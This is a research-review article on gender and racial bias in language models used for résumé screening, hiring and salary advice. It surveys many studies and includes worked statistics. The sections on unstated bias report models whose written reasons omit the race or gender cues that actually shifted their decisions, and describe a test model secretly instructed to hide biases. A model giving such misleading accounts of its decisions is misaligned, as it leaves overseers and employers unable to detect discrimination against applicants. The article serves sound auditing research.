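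Since the qualifications were identical, all 41 résumés for a job, including the original, should have tied for first place. Instead, the models favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Ethnicity made a larger difference than gender did within each ethnic group. The measure is deliberately strict, because a version that scores 89 when the best scores 90 counts as missing the shortlist. An employer with one place and many good applicants might be just as strict, but an employer with twenty places wouldn't reject a résumé over such a small gap.

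### When several models decide together

Employers could have several models decide as a committee, hoping that their errors cancel out. With a simple vote, this works only if the models err in different directions. If five models vote independently between a man and a woman, and each chooses the woman 56.9% of the time, the average in Rozado's CV experiment, the majority will choose her about 63% of the time. The vote strengthens the shared leaning because it averages out random disagreement. If one model favours women, another favours men by the same amount and a third is neutral, the majority is neutral too. But different models may well lean the same way, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns that correlated biases could lead many employers to exclude the same groups.

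Discussion can strengthen a shared leaning much further. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from physics, first developed to explain magnets, in which each member of a group is pulled towards its own preference and towards the others' choices. For a choice between two options, the basic version is

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*J* × *m*(*t*) + *h*) ÷ *T*]

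In hiring, *m* would be the group's position after each round, from −1 if everyone chooses the man to +1 if everyone chooses the woman. *J* is the pressure to conform, *h* is each member's own leaning, and *T* is the temperature, or randomness. The tanh function keeps *m* between −1 and +1. When *J* is larger than *T*, even a tiny leaning can grow until the group is nearly unanimous.

In an example with *J* = 1 and a slight leaning towards the woman (*h* = 0.05), 55% of the members choose her before any discussion at a temperature of 0.5. That share rises to 65% after one round of discussion, 80% after two and 93% after three, then levels off at about 98%. At a temperature of 2, 51% choose her at the start, and discussion never raises the share above 52.5%. The formula assumes a very large group. With the three to ten members of a typical debate between models, the change from one pattern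 to the other is more gradual.

Okawa found this pattern in experiments on two other tasks. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano put together investment portfolios, and groups of six identical models judged which of two AI-written answers was better. At low temperatures, a modest initial bias towards American shares or the models' own answers became a consensus within one or two rounds, and the decisions got worse. Higher temperatures and mixing different kinds of agents both weakened the effect.

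Evidence about hiring itself is very thin. Okawa cites a few earlier studies suggesting that discussion between models can amplify social biases, but Okawa's own experiments didn't include a group choosing between a man and a woman for a job. The results are a good reason to be wary of a committee made up of copies of one model at a low temperature, since its members start with the same leaning and have little randomness to break up a consensus. The results don't show how much such a committee would favour either gender, or whether a committee of different models would be fairer than its best member alone.

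## Why do studies find bias in opposite directions?

Results differ partly because studies test different jobs. A model can favour men for one occupation and women for another, so its average bias depends on which occupations the researchers include. Studies also measure different outcomes, and a model that is more likely to hire a woman may still suggest a lower salary for her.

The strongest evidence on occupations is *Automating inequality?*, a study of six models that appeared in the journal PNAS on 16 November 2026.

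### Six models and 98 occupations

Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan registered a plan in May 2024 to have language models write CVs for job seekers and then screen them (Elass, 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*). The prompt would describe the job seeker as a woman, describe them as a man, or leave gender out.

The published study used six much newer models: Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*). They wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, an average of 60 per model in each occupation.

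Models then scored how well the applicants suited the job. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women make up no more than 10% of workers, and higher by about the same amount where women make up more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the difference almost disappeared.

The researchers also simulated a first screening. In occupations with fewer than 10% women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to pass. How serious this gap is depends on how many people the employer advances. If half the men passed, the impact ratio would be 0.90, but if only a fifth did, it would be 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

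Registering a study in advance makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards, but that safeguard may not apply to this finding. The public part of the registration lists gender differences in the CVs and in the screening rates as the two main outcomes. It doesn't mention pay or a comparison by women's share of an occupation, although the analysis plan isn't public.

A study from Mexico provides independent support. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 artificial CVs in six occupational categories and changed only the name and stated gender. CVs for truck driving scored higher when they presented the applicant as a man, while CVs for nursing or primary school teaching scored higher when they presented the applicant as a woman. The pattern had exceptions, such as chief financial officer, where the model favoured women.

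### How opposite gaps cancel

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 matched pairs of applications for a job as an electrician and 1,000 for a job as a preschool teacher. These are the discordant pairs, with invented numbers:

| Job | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 80 | 30 | 5 points for men |
| Preschool teacher | 30 | 80 | 5 points for women |
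| Both jobs | 110 | 110 | None |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.000003 for either job alone, but there is no significant difference in the combined data because the discordant pairs split evenly. A larger sample wouldn't help, since the average gap really is zero.

Now suppose the auditor uses 1,500 pairs for electricians and 500 for preschool teachers. The same model has an overall gap of 2.5 points favouring men, or favouring women if the two numbers are reversed. Two auditors could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

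Biases that cancel out across jobs still disadvantage some applicants. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to be electricians, and 900 women and 100 men apply to be preschool teachers. If the model favours the majority gender in each job, advancing 50% of that gender and 45% of the other, it advances 495 of the 1,000 women and 495 of the 1,000 men. But only the 200 people who applied for a job held mostly by the other gender face the lower rate, so the model helps preserve the gender imbalance in each occupation.

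Circumstances other than occupation can also produce an even average. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (2026), three models assigned equally qualified nurses to tasks. They chose male nurses exactly half the time for both technical and relational work. We can learn little about gender from this, because the models picked "Candidate A" in all 288 of these choices and the researchers had made A a man half the time. When the researchers changed the patient from a woman to a man in six intimate-care tasks, the models switched from a female to a male nurse 57 times and never the other way. Many patients and hospitals might want that, so this is another systematic shift that may not be unfair.

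### How much can occupations explain?

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the Bocconi result explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. He adds that a model can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

The first claim is right for some studies. Gaebler and colleagues tested applications for teaching, and GPT-3.5's preference for women in *JobFair* was clear in healthcare, both fields where the Bocconi pattern would predict an advantage for women. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Rozado found that models favoured women across occupations and that only the strength of the preference varied with women's share of the workforce. The second claim goes too far, because a difference that runs from a disadvantage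 in some jobs to an advantage in others probably comes close to zero in some of the jobs between them.

The two patterns are easier to reconcile if a model's bias has two parts, a general leaning and an occupational stereotype. Suppose the stereotype lowers women's scores by 2.7% in the most male-dominated jobs and raises them by 2.7% in the most female-dominated ones. With no general leaning, the model would favour men in the male-dominated jobs and women in the female-dominated ones, as in the Bocconi study. Adding a general leaning of 3% towards women would put their scores 0.3% above men's in the male-dominated jobs and 5.7% above in the female-dominated ones. The model would then favour women in both groups, but more strongly in the female-dominated jobs, which is roughly Rozado's result.

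On this account, both studies could have detected the same stereotype and differed only in the general leaning. That leaning might depend on the model, the format or the cue, and the studies differ in all three. This explanation is arithmetically possible, but nobody has tested it by running both designs on the same models.

Elass's earlier summary of the Bocconi project, in *ELASS Kenza CV*, reported that leading models discriminated against women, but the published study found an average difference close to zero. The newer models may explain the change, or the researchers may have changed the occupations or the analysis.

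### Gendered wording in résumés

Most tests in this field change the name on a finished résumé. The Bocconi researchers instead had models write the résumés, and found differences there too. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties of the kind that seldom lead to promotion.

These differences remained after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender. They trained a program to guess from the remaining words whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man, and it was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that this result doesn't measure how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

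A woman could therefore lose points both because of the words a model had chosen for her and because of how the screener responded to her gender. To separate these effects, the researchers changed the stated gender on the same document. The scores changed, so gender affected them even when the wording was identical. The wording also had an effect.

A matched-pair test keeps the wording the same, so it will miss part of the difference if applicants used a language model to write their applications.

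An earlier study found that a model can change an applicant's apparent age and experience, not just the adjectives it uses. Douglas Guilbeault of Stanford, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan published it in *Nature* in 2025. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* describes how they had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical men's and women's names. ChatGPT gave the women work histories that made them seem younger and less experienced.

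The researchers then asked ChatGPT to rate the résumés, and older men got the highest ratings. The initial information had been the same for both genders. ChatGPT had invented the difference in experience and then rated the applicants partly on it.

Suppose one model assigns Scott Becker ten years of experience and Sarah Becker eight, and a screener then awards points for each year without regard to gender, so Scott scores higher. An auditor who compares applicants with equal experience will find no bias, because the comparison removes the difference that the first model created. Holding experience constant therefore makes sense for an audit of the screener alone, but not for one of the whole process.

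Age and gender also need testing together, as race and gender do, because an audit of either one alone could miss a penalty that falls mainly on older women. Occupation may matter too. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that in another part of the project, more than 6,000 people estimated the ages of workers in online images. They judged women to be younger than men, and the difference was largest in prestigious occupations such as doctor and chief executive.

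The *Nature* experiment probably exaggerates what happens to a typical applicant, who would give ChatGPT a real work history and leave less for it to invent. The Bocconi results support this, since the differences in the résumés shrank when the models were given details of an applicant's education and experience. But the models' scoring of the résumés was still biased.

### Qualified, hired and paid

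*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, posted April 2026) found that the models it tested preferred to hire women but mostly offered them less pay. The study asked about hiring and pay in separate requests, so a model made each judgment without seeing the other, and the results could differ in a way that would look inconsistent in a human manager.

The study's largest gaps come from individual models under particular prompts. In consulting, Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men when pronouns indicated gender and the prompt told it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. With all industries combined, the pay gap was under three cents. One size of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women, also with a prompt meant to reduce bias. The models are also old, because the 2026 paper is based on a 2024 thesis. The two most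 capable, GPT-4 and Gemini, did not share the tendency to pay women less.

Newer work suggests that the pay gap hasn't disappeared. These three studies used different résumés and mostly different models, but the sizes are similar:

| Study | What the model had to give | Average difference, favouring men |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Total annual pay to offer | Under 3%, all industries combined |
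| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | 0.98% to 2.82%, depending on model and role |
| Bocconi study | Recommended salary, with gender stated | 1.6% |

On a salary of $5,000 a month, the Bocconi difference is about $79, and it could reach about $186 in occupations where men's and women's pay already differs widely. An applicant might never notice the difference. Antipov explains that a woman who asks a model what salary to request may take a low figure as an objective valuation and ask for less at the interview.

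Models may answer hiring and pay questions differently because hiring is plainly a decision about merit, while a salary estimate is closer to a forecast. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias, as a hiring question might. But a model that merely predicted what an applicant would earn might give women a lower number, since American women working full time earned about 84 cents for every dollar paid to men in 2024, according to a figure the researchers cite. None of the three studies tests this explanation.

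### Separating the name from the description

The salary gap that Keita and colleagues found could come from the applicant's identity (the name, title and pronouns) or from the gendered descriptions, because their main comparison changed both together. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The gap favoured men in all six groups and remained when they repeated the analysis in 48 different ways.

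To separate identity from description, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and crossed the two, so that a man's name could appear with the descriptions written for women and the reverse. With invented salary estimates, the four versions of one résumé might look like this:

| | "Understanding" description | "Technical" description |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Emily Walker, she/her | $60,000 | $60,600 |
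| Mr. Ryan Allen, he/him | $60,400 | $61,000 |

The man gets $400 more than the woman with the same description (down either column), and the "technical" description adds $600 for the same person (across either row). The original comparison was between Mrs. Walker with the first description and Mr. Allen with the second, so its $1,000 gap combines both differences. Identity accounts for 40% of the gap in this example.

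In the real data, the descriptions written for men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role that the researchers tested this way. The effect of identity alone was less consistent and depended on the role the model was playing. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. So at least some models estimate a higher salary for a man than for a woman with the same description, but a good part of the overall gap comes from differences in how the descriptions are worded.

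It's debatable whether that part counts as gender bias, since technical skill is relevant to pay but the extra adjective gave no evidence of it. The researchers also chose the words to fit stereotypes, had language models generate most of them, and didn't check them with human readers. Their experiment shows how such wording can affect a salary estimate, but not how often it appears in real applications. The Bocconi study partly fills that gap, since its models produced gendered wording without being asked to.

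The same models looked more or less biased depending on which of their outputs Keita and colleagues examined. The written rationales used warmer adjectives for women and fewer about drive or competence. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers ignored words they had inserted into the résumés, which suggests that the models were largely repeating the résumé. The models recommended management jobs to men only slightly more often. An auditor who checked only the job recommendations would therefore have found very little, even though every model showed a salary gap.

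### When the cue, the instruction or the model changes

Even the way a résumé reveals gender can reverse a result. When the Bocconi researchers used men's and women's names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large existing pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended higher pay for them. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, the pay gaps for Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 were about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Unlike a name, a pronoun or a stated gender draws attention to gender and little else.

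Instructions in the prompt also affect the results, but not always as intended. When the Bocconi researchers asked the models to be gender-neutral, the bias barely changed. When they told the models to favour women, the scores overcorrected by more than 20%, according to SMC España. That is over seven times the disadvantage women had in male-dominated jobs, and the models favoured women in every occupation. A study that used such a prompt would find a large bias against men, mostly caused by the prompt.

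The main studies of recent chat models differ in several of these respects at once:

| Study | Jobs | Gender cue | Outcome | Usually favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Entry-level jobs | Name | Phone screen | Women, in most later models |
| Rozado | 70 occupations | Name | Choice between two | Women |
| Bocconi study | 98 occupations | Stated gender and wording | Score | The occupation's majority gender |
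| Keita and colleagues | 24 categories | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Salary | Men |

No two rows in the table differ in only one column, and the studies also used different models, so comparing their main results can't show which choice caused the disagreement. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The Bocconi study varied the occupation, Gerszberg and colleagues varied the outcome, Keita and colleagues varied the cue, and Gao and colleagues varied the model. All four factors changed the size of the bias, and all except the cue also changed which gender the models favoured.

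## Can a model pass a simple test and still be biased in use?

When asked whether women are bad at managing people, GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees. But when it assigns a woman and a man to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, it tends to give the management workshop to the man. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report many such contrasts in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

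GPT-4 did well on the initial set of standard bias tests. One consists of questions that can't be answered from the text, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell. It also treated different groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

### Julia, Ben and the two workshops

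Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Instead of timing a model, they gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels beside each. If the labels are "girl" and "boy" and the words are school subjects, the bias score is

(humanities as a share of the "girl" words) + (sciences as a share of the "boy" words) − 1

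A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means the labels match the stereotype perfectly. In one response, GPT-4 labelled five humanities and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two humanities "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided who should lead which workshop. The researchers ran both kinds of test on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Each test showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The bias was weaker in decisions than in word pairings. The reported test statistic implies that about 61% of decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

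These decisions always give each person one role, so they can't show whether a model would hire fewer women. They also make the model compare people. The difference was much smaller when GPT-4 considered one student at a time. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

GPT-4's word pairings predicted its decisions. The odds of a stereotyped decision were 2.68 times as high with a fully stereotyped score as with a neutral one, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the list it had just written may have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks mirror each other, which may limit how well the results apply to real decisions.

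Later models still make stereotyped associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that all seven models it tested linked Dutch street slang with names that suggest a migration background. The link was strongest in larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Models can also acquire a bias while they are in use. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had models allocate tasks among invented groups that didn't differ. The models developed biases about the groups and allocated the tasks less fairly than people did.

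In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2024) argues that such findings are unsurprising. Post-training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, so researchers can always find another prompt that reveals an unwelcome association. Jessica suggests judging a demonstration of bias partly by how likely the task is in practice, and gives résumé ranking as a task that matters. By that standard, the workshop test is weak evidence about hiring, and a realistic screening test would be much better.

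### Adding a company to the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple screening test and added details that an employer might include. They took real IT résumés (111 in most tests), changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate.

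The realistic prompts described a mid-level IT role at Meta, listed the locations and quoted the description of company culture from Meta's careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Every prompt, plain or realistic, included one of four instructions against bias, so any gaps appeared despite those instructions. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged across the four instructions, when models answered only "yes" or "no".

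| Model | Gender gap, plain | Gender gap, Meta | Racial gap, plain | Racial gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 for women | 0.3 for women | 0.5 for Black names | 2.1 for Black names |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 for women | 2.6 for women | 0.7 for white names | 10.3 for Black names |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 for women | 2.0 for women | 0.5 for Black names | 3.8 for Black names |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.3 for men | 6.8 for women | 1.9 for Black names | 11.6 for Black names |
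| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 for women | 4.9 for women | 1.1 for Black names | 8.9 for Black names |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 for women | 2.6 for women | 0.5 for Black names | 8.4 for Black names |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 for women | 6.1 for women | 1.1 for Black names | 6.6 for Black names |

The study's headline difference of up to 12 points matches Mistral's racial gap, and the gender gaps were usually smaller. Mistral and Claude are better examples than GPT-4o of models that pass a simple gender test and fail a realistic one, because GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the plain test.

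Asking GPT-4o and Gemini for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced their gaps, but the top-10% instruction widened them again. With that instruction, GPT-4o advanced about 24% of women and 16% of men. The gap is only 7.8 points, but the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

Meta's careers page includes passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour women and Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed those passages, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with text from General Motors and the software company Palantir. A company's name alone probably doesn't cause the gaps, because Gao and colleagues named the firm in every prompt and found much smaller gaps, though they mostly tested other models.

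The racial gaps may have grown partly because the realistic prompts made the models stricter, which can put more applicants near the borderline. Mistral's callback rate fell from 87% to 40%, and among the four open models, the two whose callback rates fell most also had the largest racial gaps. But Mistral's racial gap grew sixfold. If applicants' scores followed a bell curve, its drop in callbacks would not quite double the gap that a fixed preference produces. The added details therefore seem to have strengthened the preference as well as making it more visible.

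The prompts were only partly realistic, because they described the company's culture at length but included very little about the job's requirements, which a real screener would normally have. The error bars are also probably too narrow, because their calculation assumes that the results under the four instructions are independent, even though the résumés were the same.

### A college instead of a name

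Removing names doesn't necessarily hide an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's description in the prompt, all four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points.

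A college is also associated with prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tried to limit this problem by choosing colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Their best evidence that race matters is that the gaps shrank when they edited the models' internal signals for race. They didn't test whether naming a women's college has a similar effect.

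### Reasons that leave out race and gender

An employer may not catch a model's bias by reading the model's explanations of its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings where the decisions were significantly biased. They searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any explanation that mentioned race or gender.

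They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers, in a setting where it favoured women and Black candidates by 10 to 11 points. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude noted that the experience was all in government, but judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, Claude treated the same background as a reason to doubt that he belonged in the top tier, and recommended rejection. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

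Some of the 63 decisions might have changed on a second run even if the name had stayed the same, and in those cases the written reasoning left nothing out. But random variation can't explain why the decisions changed so much more often in favour of women and Black candidates, and that pattern doesn't show in the written reasons.

### An automated search for unstated bias

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They define an unstated bias as an attribute that significantly shifts a model's decisions but the model seldom gives as a reason. Saying that a fact from the résumé is "not a factor" counts as giving it as a reason, but only repeating the fact doesn't.

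Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 varied applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might matter. For hiring it proposed 260.
2. Other models write two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the attribute and one that removes it, and check that nothing else has changed. This check eliminated 167 proposals, and three more were duplicates, which left 90.
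3. The model under test judges ordinary applications and explains its decisions. If it cites an attribute in more than 30% of its explanations, the method drops that attribute.
4. The model judges the edited pairs, starting with about 200 pairs per attribute and roughly doubling the number at each stage. The method drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of discordant pairs, along with any that has almost no chance of reaching significance.
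5. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, decides which of the remaining attributes to report. The threshold is stricter at early stages, because repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm.

To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalize certain attributes in loan applications. The method found 34 of 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly.

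### Seven models screening software engineers

For hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and a technical job at Meta. The table gives the unstated biases in percentage points. Some cells contain a range because the method tested several ways of revealing the same attribute, such as a first name or a pronoun.

| Model | Gap favouring women | Gap favouring Black candidates | Attributes excluded because the model cited them (of 90) |
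|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None reported | 3.3 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | None reported | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | None reported | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None reported | 2.7 to 3.1 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 | 65 |

Five of the seven models had an unstated bias in favour of women. Men hold most software engineering jobs, so a stereotype about who does this work would have favoured men. The study tested only this occupation, so it can't show whether the models would favour women as much, or more, for a nursing job.

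"None reported" doesn't mean that a model was unbiased. Grok has no gender result mainly because it cited gender too often for the bias to count as unstated. Gemma 3 12B did so in two of the six versions of the gender test, and in the other four the method either found no significant effect or didn't test that version. The paper's results table describes such exclusions as significant effects, but the method drops many attributes before testing their significance, so most exclusions are evidence neither for a bias nor against one. An excluded effect can also be much larger than the reported ones. In a follow-up test, evidence of good English raised the callback rate by 21.5 points, but the method excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of the relevant explanations. (An employer might well consider that a legitimate reason.)

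Grok mentions demographic details unusually often. It mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes Grok brought up an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, which the method still counted as citing it. Grok's list of unstated biases is therefore short more because it mentions these details than because its decisions are fair.

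Whether a bias counts as stated or unstated can also depend on how an application reveals gender. Claude Sonnet 4 cited gender too often in some versions of the test but not in others. In another check, the model used to detect these citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples, which is good, but it could still make mistakes near the 30% cut-off.

Arcuschin and colleagues say their 3-to-5-point gaps should be read as lower bounds because their strict statistics suppress borderline results. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found. When a test can detect only fairly large gaps, the gaps it detects are more likely to be overestimates, because a small gap passes only if chance makes it look larger.

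Some of the published confidence intervals are too wide because the researchers calculated them with a formula for independent samples, which ignores the extra precision from pairing. For example, GPT-4.1's 3.0-point gap favouring women passed a strict significance test, but its interval includes zero, running from 0.3 points favouring men to 6.2 points favouring women.

### Differences inside the model

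A model may also treat men and women differently at an intermediate stage without giving them different answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in three small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Fuentes and Mueller compared a model's average activations for sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", with those for sentences by beginners. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *e*, that roughly represents expertise. For any other text with activations *h*, the expertise score is

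*E* = (*h* · *e*) ÷ ‖*e*‖

This measures how far the activations lie in the direction of expertise. To check that the direction affects hiring, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from the models' activations while the models judged IT résumés. Gemma 2 2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. Adding the direction raised the rate to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

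They then changed only the names on 111 résumés. The internal scores differed by race and gender, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of a model's answers can underestimate the distinctions it makes internally.

The expertise score doesn't always measure how favourably a model judges a candidate. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones, so a higher score for one group wouldn't necessarily help that group. A second direction, which the researchers derived from relevant and irrelevant résumés, separated accepted from rejected candidates much better in that model.

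### Do internal differences count as bias?

Fuentes and Mueller think an internal difference in how a model treats people can count as bias even if it never changes a decision. They define bias as a mechanism in which irrelevant attributes such as gender inform a model's internal reasoning about what a person can do. If bias instead means a systematic shift in decisions, such a difference doesn't qualify, even if it looks unfair.

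Such differences may matter because a yes-or-no answer hides most of what goes into it. The lack of a significant gap on 111 résumés may just mean that few of those candidates were borderline, and a gap could appear if the employer later raised its standard. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against treating neutral-looking output as proof that a model has no bias.

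However, a model may need some information about gender for harmless purposes, such as choosing the right pronoun. Bai and colleagues similarly note that a model without any associations might be unable to recognize a stereotype. Fuentes and Mueller showed that deliberately pushing a model along the expertise direction changes its decisions, but the natural differences between groups could be too small to have that effect, or other signals could cancel them out.

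An internal difference is therefore better evidence that a model might discriminate than that it does. An employer or auditor could test for discrimination by raising the hiring standard in small steps and checking whether a gap in callbacks appears.

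## Where does the bias come from?

A language model could get a gender bias from the text it learned to predict, from the post-training that turned it into an assistant, or from the results it receives while doing a task. The evidence suggests that stereotypes about occupations come from the text, and that post-training strengthens a general leaning towards women. Models can also form new biases from experience, but this can't explain the gaps in most hiring tests, which don't include information about how hires turned out.

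### Stereotypes in the training text

A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pre-training. If that text usually refers to nurses as "she", the model learns to expect that pronoun.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, checked this with OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned it. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 85%. When the pre-trained model continued neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", it followed the same pattern and mentioned women even less than the training text did.

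Models learn such associations early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, using more than 780 model copies saved at different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The bias tended to be stronger for words that appeared together unusually often in the training text.

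That is only a correlation, but the researchers also compared models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests. They had only one model per mixture, so some of the change could be due to chance variation between training runs.

Training text is a good explanation for why models in the Bocconi study favoured each occupation's majority gender, but a poor one for the general leaning towards women, because the text links most occupations with men. A model that hired by those associations alone would prefer men for most jobs.

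### The same model before and after post-training

Post-training could explain why most later models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men, but models released in different years also differ in size and training text. Comparing one model before and after post-training is a better test.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The résumés differed in qualifications and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers used regression to separate the effects of these factors.

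The paper's estimates imply that the pre-trained versions would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 50.6% of the time, and the post-trained versions 53.2%. The paper describes this as a 396% increase in women's advantage, which is correct but sounds dramatic because the initial advantage was small. The advantage for Black candidates grew by a similar proportion, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%.

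The regression also shows how women's advantage varies with their share of an occupation. These figures, calculated from its coefficients, are the chances of choosing the woman in a job with average pay and employment:

| | Most male-dominated occupation | Most female-dominated occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| After post-training | 52.7% | 53.6% |

Post-training raised women's chances by two to three points in both kinds of job. The difference between the two kinds existed before post-training and didn't change significantly. This fits the idea that a model's bias combines an occupational stereotype with a general leaning, and suggests that the two come mostly from different stages of training. But the estimate of that change is so imprecise that post-training could have removed the occupational difference entirely or made it somewhat larger.

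Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in what models write. The fully post-trained version of OLMo over-represented women in most occupations, but it still mentioned them less often in jobs stereotyped as male. The preferred answers in its post-training data had a more even balance of gendered words than the rejected ones, which may have pushed the model in that direction. However, the researchers had to prompt the pre-trained and post-trained versions differently, because a pre-trained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions.

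### A new preference or a sharper judge?

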